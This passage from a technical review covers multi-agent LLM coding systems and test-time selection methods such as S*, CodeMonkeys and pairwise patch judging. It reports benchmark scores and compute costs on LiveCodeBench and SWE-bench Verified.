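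Withholding information in this way made up only 0.8% of the failures in the breakdown, while failing to ask about something unclear made up 6.8%. A message that does arrive can still be useless. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists four kinds of failed handoff: missing data, references that shift in meaning, corrupted content, and a task the recipient is unable to do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds cases in which an agent delegates work but does not use the result.

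In *An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (Donato, Hagar-Dent and colleagues, 2026), each agent summarised its work for the next, and the summaries named 84% to 91% of the files that the agent had changed. The researchers consider this accurate enough, and some summaries may have described a change without naming the file. But a summary can also name a file and omit an important detail, such as a new parameter that every caller must now supply.

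Missing details of this kind lead to conflicting edits, as in the earlier example where one agent switches a price to cents while another still expects dollars. In CodeTeam, giving each agent its own branch, a private copy of the project, made almost no difference, which suggests that separate workspaces do not solve this problem. When Wang and colleagues stopped updating the developers' notes on each other's interfaces, the share of tests passed fell by 3.4 points. That drop could be chance, but a score for the project's structure also fell by a statistically significant amount.

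### Teams of different models

One reply to these objections is that the agents should be different models, because models with different training may make different mistakes and notice each other's. *MARTI-MARS²* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models while they worked together on programming problems. The agents build a tree of programs, and each step either starts a new program or revises an existing one. During training, the software compares each program's reward with the rewards of others in the same tree.

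The researchers compared training a single agent in the ordinary way, training one model in several roles, and training two different models together. After training, each system could generate 60 programs per LiveCodeBench problem and had to choose one. The results below are for models with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.1 |
| Single agent | 58.3 |
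| One model in several roles | 59.4 |
| Two different models | 62.3 |

Going from one model to two gave the largest gain, but that gain is only about five problems if the set had 175, as the scores suggest. The training records support the explanation. When one model played all the roles, it improved quickly at first, but the rewards within a tree became more alike and progress stopped. The two-model team did not stall like this. Wang and colleagues matched the amount of training data and the number of programs generated, but each additional model had its own set of eight graphics processors during training.

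Training with a different model also helped Qwen3-8B when it worked alone with one attempt per problem. It scored 4.4 points higher than after ordinary training and 2.9 points higher than after training with copies of itself. A team may therefore be useful for training even where a single agent is cheaper to run.

### Training the roles together

Instead of changing the models, Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-Code*, trained a planner and a coder for their roles. They first measured how much the other agents in existing teams help the coder, using a quantity they call collaboration gain:

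CG = 1 − (coder's pass rate alone) / (coder's pass rate with help)

If a coder solves 48% of tasks alone, the gain is 0.2 when a plan raises its score to 60% and −0.2 when a plan lowers it to 40%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, existing teams often had small gains and sometimes negative ones.

CoRe-Code's training has two stages. In the first, the planner writes several plans for a problem, and the coder writes several programs from each. A plan gets a higher reward if its programs pass more tests and run efficiently. This avoids having to judge a plan by reading it. In the second stage, the planner stays fixed, and the coder learns to turn the planner's plans into correct programs that use little memory. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one submission. Its fourth row gives the best result from four methods of training a single model, chosen separately for each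 benchmark.

| Method | LiveBench | MBPP | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 32.8 | 67.7 | 21.3 | 6.2 |
| Untrained planner and coder | 33.9 | 68.5 | 22.6 | 8.9 |
| MapCoder, untrained | 32.7 | 72.3 | 22.8 | 7.4 |
| Best single-model training | 37.1 | 73.4 | 28.5 | 9.1 |
| CoRe-Code | 37.7 | 73.9 | 27.4 | 11.7 |

Training improved the team by up to five points. But a single trained model achieved much of the same gain, coming within a point of CoRe-Code on two benchmarks and beating it on CodeContests. The comparison also slightly favours the team, because CoRe-Code writes a plan as well as a program for every problem. However, CoRe-Code was more consistent, since no single-model method did well on all four benchmarks.

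Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, report a larger advantage for teams with the same limit on calls. On 120 small coding problems, a single model passed 61.3% of tests, an untrained team 68.1% and a trained team 74.6%. This evidence is weak because the paper does not name the model and includes no trained single agent, so the gain from 68.1% to 74.6% could come from training rather than teamwork.

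### Projects too large for one context

The remaining reply is that some projects are too large to fit in a single agent's context. Donato and colleagues tested how well role-based teams handle such projects. They took 12 Java projects created in 2025, after the end of GPT-5's training data, and had GPT-5 write a requirements document for each from the project's own documentation. GPT-5 then tried to build the software in three ways: with a single call, with a team that followed a plan from start to finish, and with a team that also checked its code against the requirements and corrected it, up to ten times. The table shows the results for the three most complex projects, which have more than 40,000 lines of code each.

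| Method | Lines written | Share of original lines (%) | Classes that compiled (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 2,237 | 2 | 36 | $0.28 |
| Team without review | 3,064 | 3 | 25 | $1.40 |
| Team with review | 1,140 | 1 | 43 | $1.05 |

The systems produced between 1% and 25% of the expected code for all but the three smallest projects, depending on the project and on whether one counts lines, methods or classes. For those three, they wrote between 85% and 239% of the original number of lines. The output barely grew with project size. A single call wrote about 1,400 lines for the smallest projects and 2,200 for the largest, and planning dozens of tasks for several agents made little difference.

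The team with review produced code that was more similar to the developers' code, and a language model found traces of 78% of the required behaviours in it, compared with 61% for the single call and 55% for the team without review. But these measures do not show that the code works. The original projects' tests could not run on the new code, and the reviewing agent never used a compiler, which is probably why most classes still failed to compile. The team also used about three to four times as many tokens as the single call, and Donato and colleagues did not test what a single agent could do with the same number of tokens and a compiler.

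These experiments also don't test the argument about context directly. The descriptions in CodeTeam's benchmark average about 18,800 tokens, which a single current model can easily read. CodeTeam offers some indirect support, since its developer agents did about as well with short notes on related files as with the complete files, so a team could work on a project that no member has read in full. *WybeCoder* reports that its team kept improving large files over hundreds of calls, but describes this evidence as anecdotal.

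Larger teams also cost more to run. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of different sizes on building web applications. Total token use kept rising as the team grew, although use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. A single agent can instead handle a long project by summarising its earlier work and continuing with a shorter history. It loses details too, but it does not have to keep several agents' versions of the project consistent.

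## Combining the methods and counting their cost

A system can write several programs, revise each of them and then choose one. Revision may then fix the nearly correct programs before the selector judges them. If the system instead chooses first and revises only the winner, it avoids most of the revision work but may discard a program that needed one small repair. For work on GitHub issues, Jiang and colleagues distinguish five phases: preparing the project, locating the fault, repairing it, validating patches and selecting one. A system may move back and forth between these phases, they add.

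The costs multiply. Sixteen programs with up to two revisions each can mean writing 48 programs before selection begins.

### Revising in parallel, then comparing pairs

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S\**, combined sampling, revision and selection for programming contests. Their system, S\*, works in four steps:

1. The model writes 16 programs at a temperature of 0.7.
2. The software runs each program on the examples in the task. If a program fails, the model receives the results and revises it, up to twice.
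3. A language model writes test inputs, and the software groups the programs by their outputs.
4. The software takes one program from each of two groups, and the language model writes inputs meant to separate them. It reads both programs' outputs and picks the better program. After every pair of groups has met, S\* submits a random program from the group with the most wins.

If step 4 compared the two perfect-square programs, the model might propose the input 36. It would then choose which of the outputs, 49 or 36, fits the words "greater than". CodeT, by contrast, needs a model to predict the correct output in advance.

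The table shows the percentage of 511 LiveCodeBench problems solved. Voting means choosing from the largest group of 16 unrevised programs.

| Model | One attempt | Voting | S\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 29.4 | 40.5 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 47.4 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1 | 75.8 | 85.7 |
| o1-mini | 76.5 | 81.6 | 85.3 |

S\* beat voting by 4 to 14 points for these models, but the budgets were unequal because S\* could write up to three times as many programs. Li and colleagues say they did not try to minimise cost, and they give no figures in tokens or dollars. Experiments with the largest model took a day on eight H100 processors.

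The final comparisons account for only a small part of the gain. In a separate test with eight candidates and four models, choosing at random among programs that passed the examples solved 53.8% of problems on average. Choosing with an LLM judge that compared pairs of programs without running them solved 55.7%, and choosing with the separating inputs solved 57.5%. The paper also concludes that ordinary generated tests gave no improvement, citing an average of 53.1%, but the four scores it lists for them average 55.3%, about the same as the judge.

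### CodeMonkeys and its bill

Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, built a comparable system for SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did most of the work:

1. A cheaper model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reads every Python file in the project except the tests and marks those relevant to the issue. Claude ranks them, and the most important go into a context of up to 128,000 tokens that all later attempts share.
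2. Claude writes a script that reproduces the issue, then a patch, and revises both after seeing what happens when they run. It makes ten independent attempts per issue.
3. The software runs all ten scripts on all ten patches and keeps the three patches that pass the most.
4. Claude writes new tests to tell these three apart, reads the results and picks one.

Picking a patch at random would have solved 45.8% of the issues. CodeMonkeys solved 57.4%, and at least one of the ten patches was correct for 69.8%, so selection achieved about half of the possible gain over random choice. The filter in step 3 was essential to this, because Claude did better than a simple count of passed tests when choosing among the top three patches, but worse when choosing among all ten.

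| Step | Cost for 500 issues | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant files | $354 | 15.4 |
| Writing the first test scripts | $440 | 19.2 |
| Writing and revising patches | $1,366 | 59.6 |
| Choosing a patch | $132 | 5.8 |
| Total | $2,292 | 100 |

This comes to $4.58 per issue, including 26 cents for the final choice. The 26 cents understates the cost of selection, because the filter also uses the $440 of test scripts, though these guided the revisions as well. Sharing the context across the ten attempts at each issue saved about $3,000. Reading all the files once per issue cost $334, and reading them separately for each attempt would have cost about $3,340, more than everything else combined.

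Ehrlich and colleagues also varied how they divided the budget between more attempts and more rounds of revision. Beyond the first few attempts and rounds, settings with similar costs reached similar coverage. Their final scores can still differ, because having more attempts makes selection harder, and a single long attempt needs no selection.

The same selector gained less from a mixed pool. CodeMonkeys combined its chosen patches with those of the four leading systems of January 2025. At least one of the five patches was correct for 80.8% of the issues, and a random pick would have solved 60.9%. The selector solved 66.2%, about a quarter of the possible gain over a random pick, while the best single system had solved 62.8%.

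### Cheap checks before expensive ones

CodeMonkeys' filter shows why a system should start with checks that take little compute. They leave fewer candidates for the judge, which takes more compute, and can also remove candidates it would have misjudged. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as *Reward Models Enable Scalable Code Verification by Trading Accuracy for Throughput*, measured both effects. Its method runs a few tests on each program, discards those that fail and ranks the rest with a small trained verifier.

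This approach handles 11.64 times as many programs per second as running every test on every program and is 8.26% less accurate, according to the February 2026 version. The figures in the first version were almost the same, at 11.65 times and 8.33%. The loss is relative, so on a benchmark where running every test gives 50% accuracy, accuracy would fall by about four percentage points.

The table shows results on CodeContests, where each method chose among 64 programs by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

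| Method | Problems solved (%) | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 6.3 | 23 |
| Ten tests, then the most common program | 17.1 | 121 |
| Ten tests, then the verifier | 18.1 | 66 |
| All tests | 20.7 | 3 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the ten tests. Adding the verifier raised accuracy by one percentage point and halved the speed. On HumanEval, however, it lowered the score from 92.5% to 90.1%.

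The test filter is necessary because the verifier overrates programs with small errors, such as `/` where the task needs `//`. On average, the verifier gave middling ranks to the programs that the tests removed. It already ranked programs with syntax errors near the bottom, so a syntax check made little difference.

The filter uses the benchmark's own tests, so the method saves time only for someone who already has reliable tests. That person could also run the remaining tests on the programs that pass the filter. This should preserve full accuracy in a fraction of the time, since ten tests removed 90% to 97% of the CodeContests programs, but Orlanski and colleagues leave the idea to future work.

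DiffCodeGen, the system presented in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), selects among candidates when no tests exist. It generates inputs with a fuzzer, a tool that keeps altering inputs and saves those that reach new parts of a program. It then compares how the candidates behave on these inputs, making no model calls during selection. He and colleagues report that it matches or beats leading methods with a fraction of their time and tokens. However, a fuzzer may discard an input that exposes a fault if the input reaches no new code. In the faulty perfect-square program, the input 36 follows the same branches as 35, so a fuzzer that had already tried 35 would not save 36 on coverage alone.

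### A token budget for 16 attempts

With agents, the compute-heavy judge is often a verifier that reads whole trajectories. In R2E-Gym's hybrid workflow, such a verifier scores all 16 attempts and keeps half. The workflow later uses the stored scores to choose among the attempts that remain after the tests.

Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, replaced the first reading with information that the agent's model has already computed. For each step, their filter averages the model's hidden states separately over its reasoning, its tool calls and the output it received. It then compares each average with those from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training trajectories:

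m = distance to the nearest failed state − distance to the nearest successful state

A positive m means the step looks more like part of a success. The filter averages m over the trajectory, giving step t a weight of t so that later steps count more. It ranks the 16 attempts separately on reasoning, tool calls and output, and takes each attempt's worst rank. It then averages that rank with one from a small trained scorer and keeps the best eight attempts. The verifier reads only those that also pass the tests, about four per issue.

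The table works out the budget for one issue with DeepSWE-Preview, an open 32-billion-parameter model, in thousands of tokens.

| | Verifier reads all 16 | LatentSift filters first |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 16 attempts | 850 | 850 |
| Verifier | 16 × 51.7 = 827 | 3.9 × 46.2 = 181 |
| Writing tests | 208 | 211 |
| Total | 1,885 | 1,242 |

The filter cut verification by 62% but the whole budget by only 34%, because it left the budget for the attempts unchanged. The share of issues solved rose from 59.3% to 60.1%, a gain of four issues. Across three other combinations of agent and model, the filter cut verification tokens by about half and changed the score by between −0.3 and +1.2 points.

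A much simpler filter, which keeps the attempts with the fewest steps, sometimes does nearly as well as LatentSift. One R2E-Gym agent solved 47.6% of the issues when this filter kept eight attempts, compared with 47.7% with LatentSift. With DeepSWE-Preview, the simpler filter was 1.7 points worse. LatentSift also needs the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally provide.

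### Eight fixed patches, many selectors

When complete systems are compared, a higher score can come from better patches or from better selection among them. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of selection by generating eight patches for each SWE-bench Verified issue once and giving the same patches to every selector. The comparison method had a model judge each pair of patches in both orders and counted a win only if both verdicts agreed. The table shows the percentage of issues solved with patches from four models.

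| Selector | GPT-5.4 nano | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 68.4 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 56.0 |
| Shortest patch | 69.4 | 65.4 | 29.4 | 62.8 |
| First patch | 68.4 | 68.6 | 54.8 | 61.8 |
| Patch most like the others | 70.0 | 67.4 | 57.4 | 62.6 |
| Comparison in pairs | 75.7 | 72.3 | 67.1 | 61.0 |
| At least one correct | 79.0 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 74.8 |

Pairwise comparison helped most for three of the four models, but on Gemma's patches it did worse than taking the first patch. Rules based on length were unreliable, and choosing the shortest patch cut the score for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B nearly in half.

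For GPT-5.4 nano, the best selector collected five separate yes-or-no verdicts on each patch and dropped patches with no favourable verdict. It then compared the rest and solved 76.4% of the issues, three more issues than comparison without this filter. A knockout tournament, which uses fewer comparisons, solved 74.6%. The paper's figure for the best selector, 78.3% of the possible gain, is measured from a separate run that solved 67.0%. The figure is about 75% when measured from a random pick among the same eight patches.

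Giving the judge access to the project also raised the score with Qwen3.6-27B's patches from 67.0% to 69.6%, although each judgement took longer.

The table below shows what selection added to the cost for GPT-5.4 nano.

| Judgements per pair and order | Cost per issue | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random pick) | $0.90 | 68.4 |
| 1 | $0.97 | 75.5 |
| 3 | $1.10 | 76.2 |
| 15 | $1.85 | 75.9 |

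Most of the gain came from seven cents of judging, and the most expensive setting did no better than the one with three judgements. But a single patch without judging costs only about 11 cents, so the full price of the improvement, including the extra attempts, is closer to 86 cents. Sunkaraneni and colleagues cite a published result for Claude Opus 4.5 of 76.4% at $1.05 per issue. The settings differ, but eight cheap attempts with a judge apparently cost about as much as using a stronger model.

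Judging took only 2.8% of the tokens in this study, whereas verification took more than half in Han and colleagues' original workflow. One reason is that the judge here read patches instead of whole trajectories. Another is that the two studies seem to count tokens differently. An agent resends its growing history to the model at every step, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues include these repeats in their count of 15.1 million input tokens for eight attempts. Han and colleagues report about 53,000 tokens per attempt, roughly the length of one trajectory, so they apparently count each token once. On LiveCodeBench, where writing a program takes one call, judging used 75% of the tokens.

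### What the laboratories have published

AI companies have used similar combinations for their published results. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2, from 2023, generated up to a million programs per contest problem but submitted at most ten. It filtered and grouped the programs much as the first AlphaCode did, then used a scoring model to pick the best one from each of the ten largest groups.

OpenAI entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, with o1-ioi, a system that used hand-designed rules to group and select candidate programs. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a later model, o3, did better on the same six problems without those rules and passed the gold-medal threshold. During training, o3 had learned to write slow but simple solutions and use them to check the outputs of its fast ones, so part of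 the selection now took place within each attempt. Because the contest allows 50 submissions per problem, the result does not show how well o3 does with a single attempt.

Hand-designed selection remained useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b. Their system grouped many programs by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each group in turn.

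Anthropic's 2025 announcements of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 describe high-compute runs on SWE-bench Verified. The company generated several patches per issue, discarded those that broke the project's visible regression tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised Sonnet 4's score from 72.7% to 80.2% and Sonnet 4.5's from 77.2% to 82.0%. The announcements do not give the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot calculate how much compute these gains required.

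Some products from 2026 divide and review work instead of repeating it. In February, Anthropic added experimental agent teams to Claude Code, its programming tool. A lead agent assigns tasks to other agents, which have their own contexts and can message each other. Anthropic warns in the documentation that teams use far more tokens than a single session, and recommends a single session for sequential work or edits to the same file. Anthropic's Code Review, from March, uses several agents to look for faults in a proposed change, then checks their findings to remove false alarms. Developers still decide what to do with the change.

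### Gains at higher accuracy

On a given benchmark, the gain from several attempts tends to shrink as single attempts improve. On LiveCodeBench, S\* added 25 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 17 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 9 for o1-mini. On SWE-bench Verified, selection added 12 points to a random pick in CodeMonkeys and 8 for GPT-5.4 nano, while *LLM-as-a-Verifier* added 2 to an average of 76.1%. These systems differ in more than accuracy, so the trend is only approximate. Very weak models also gain less, because they seldom write a correct program to choose; S\* added just under 10 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters.

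The gain is larger again on harder tasks. S\* raised o1-mini's score on CodeContests by 16 points, from 32.7% to 48.5%, nearly twice its gain on LiveCodeBench. At least one of the revised programs was correct for 58.2% of the problems, so perfect selection would have added almost 10 points more.

Selection also falls well short of a perfect choice where the judge has little useful evidence. Pairwise comparison fell 14 points short with Gemma's patches and nearly 10 points short with those of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When the Qwen model wrote five programs per LiveCodeBench problem, choosing among them by comparison solved 75.2% of the problems, the same share as filtering them with the examples in the task. A perfect choice would have solved 81.0%.

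For GPT-5.4 nano, selection is no longer the main limit. Of the 118 issues that the best selector failed to solve, only 13 had a correct patch among the model's eight attempts. Doubling the attempts to 16 raised coverage by 0.2 points, to 79.2%. Some of the other 105 issues are probably among the roughly 82 that OpenAI's audit found defective, and neither a better selector nor more attempts would reliably solve those.
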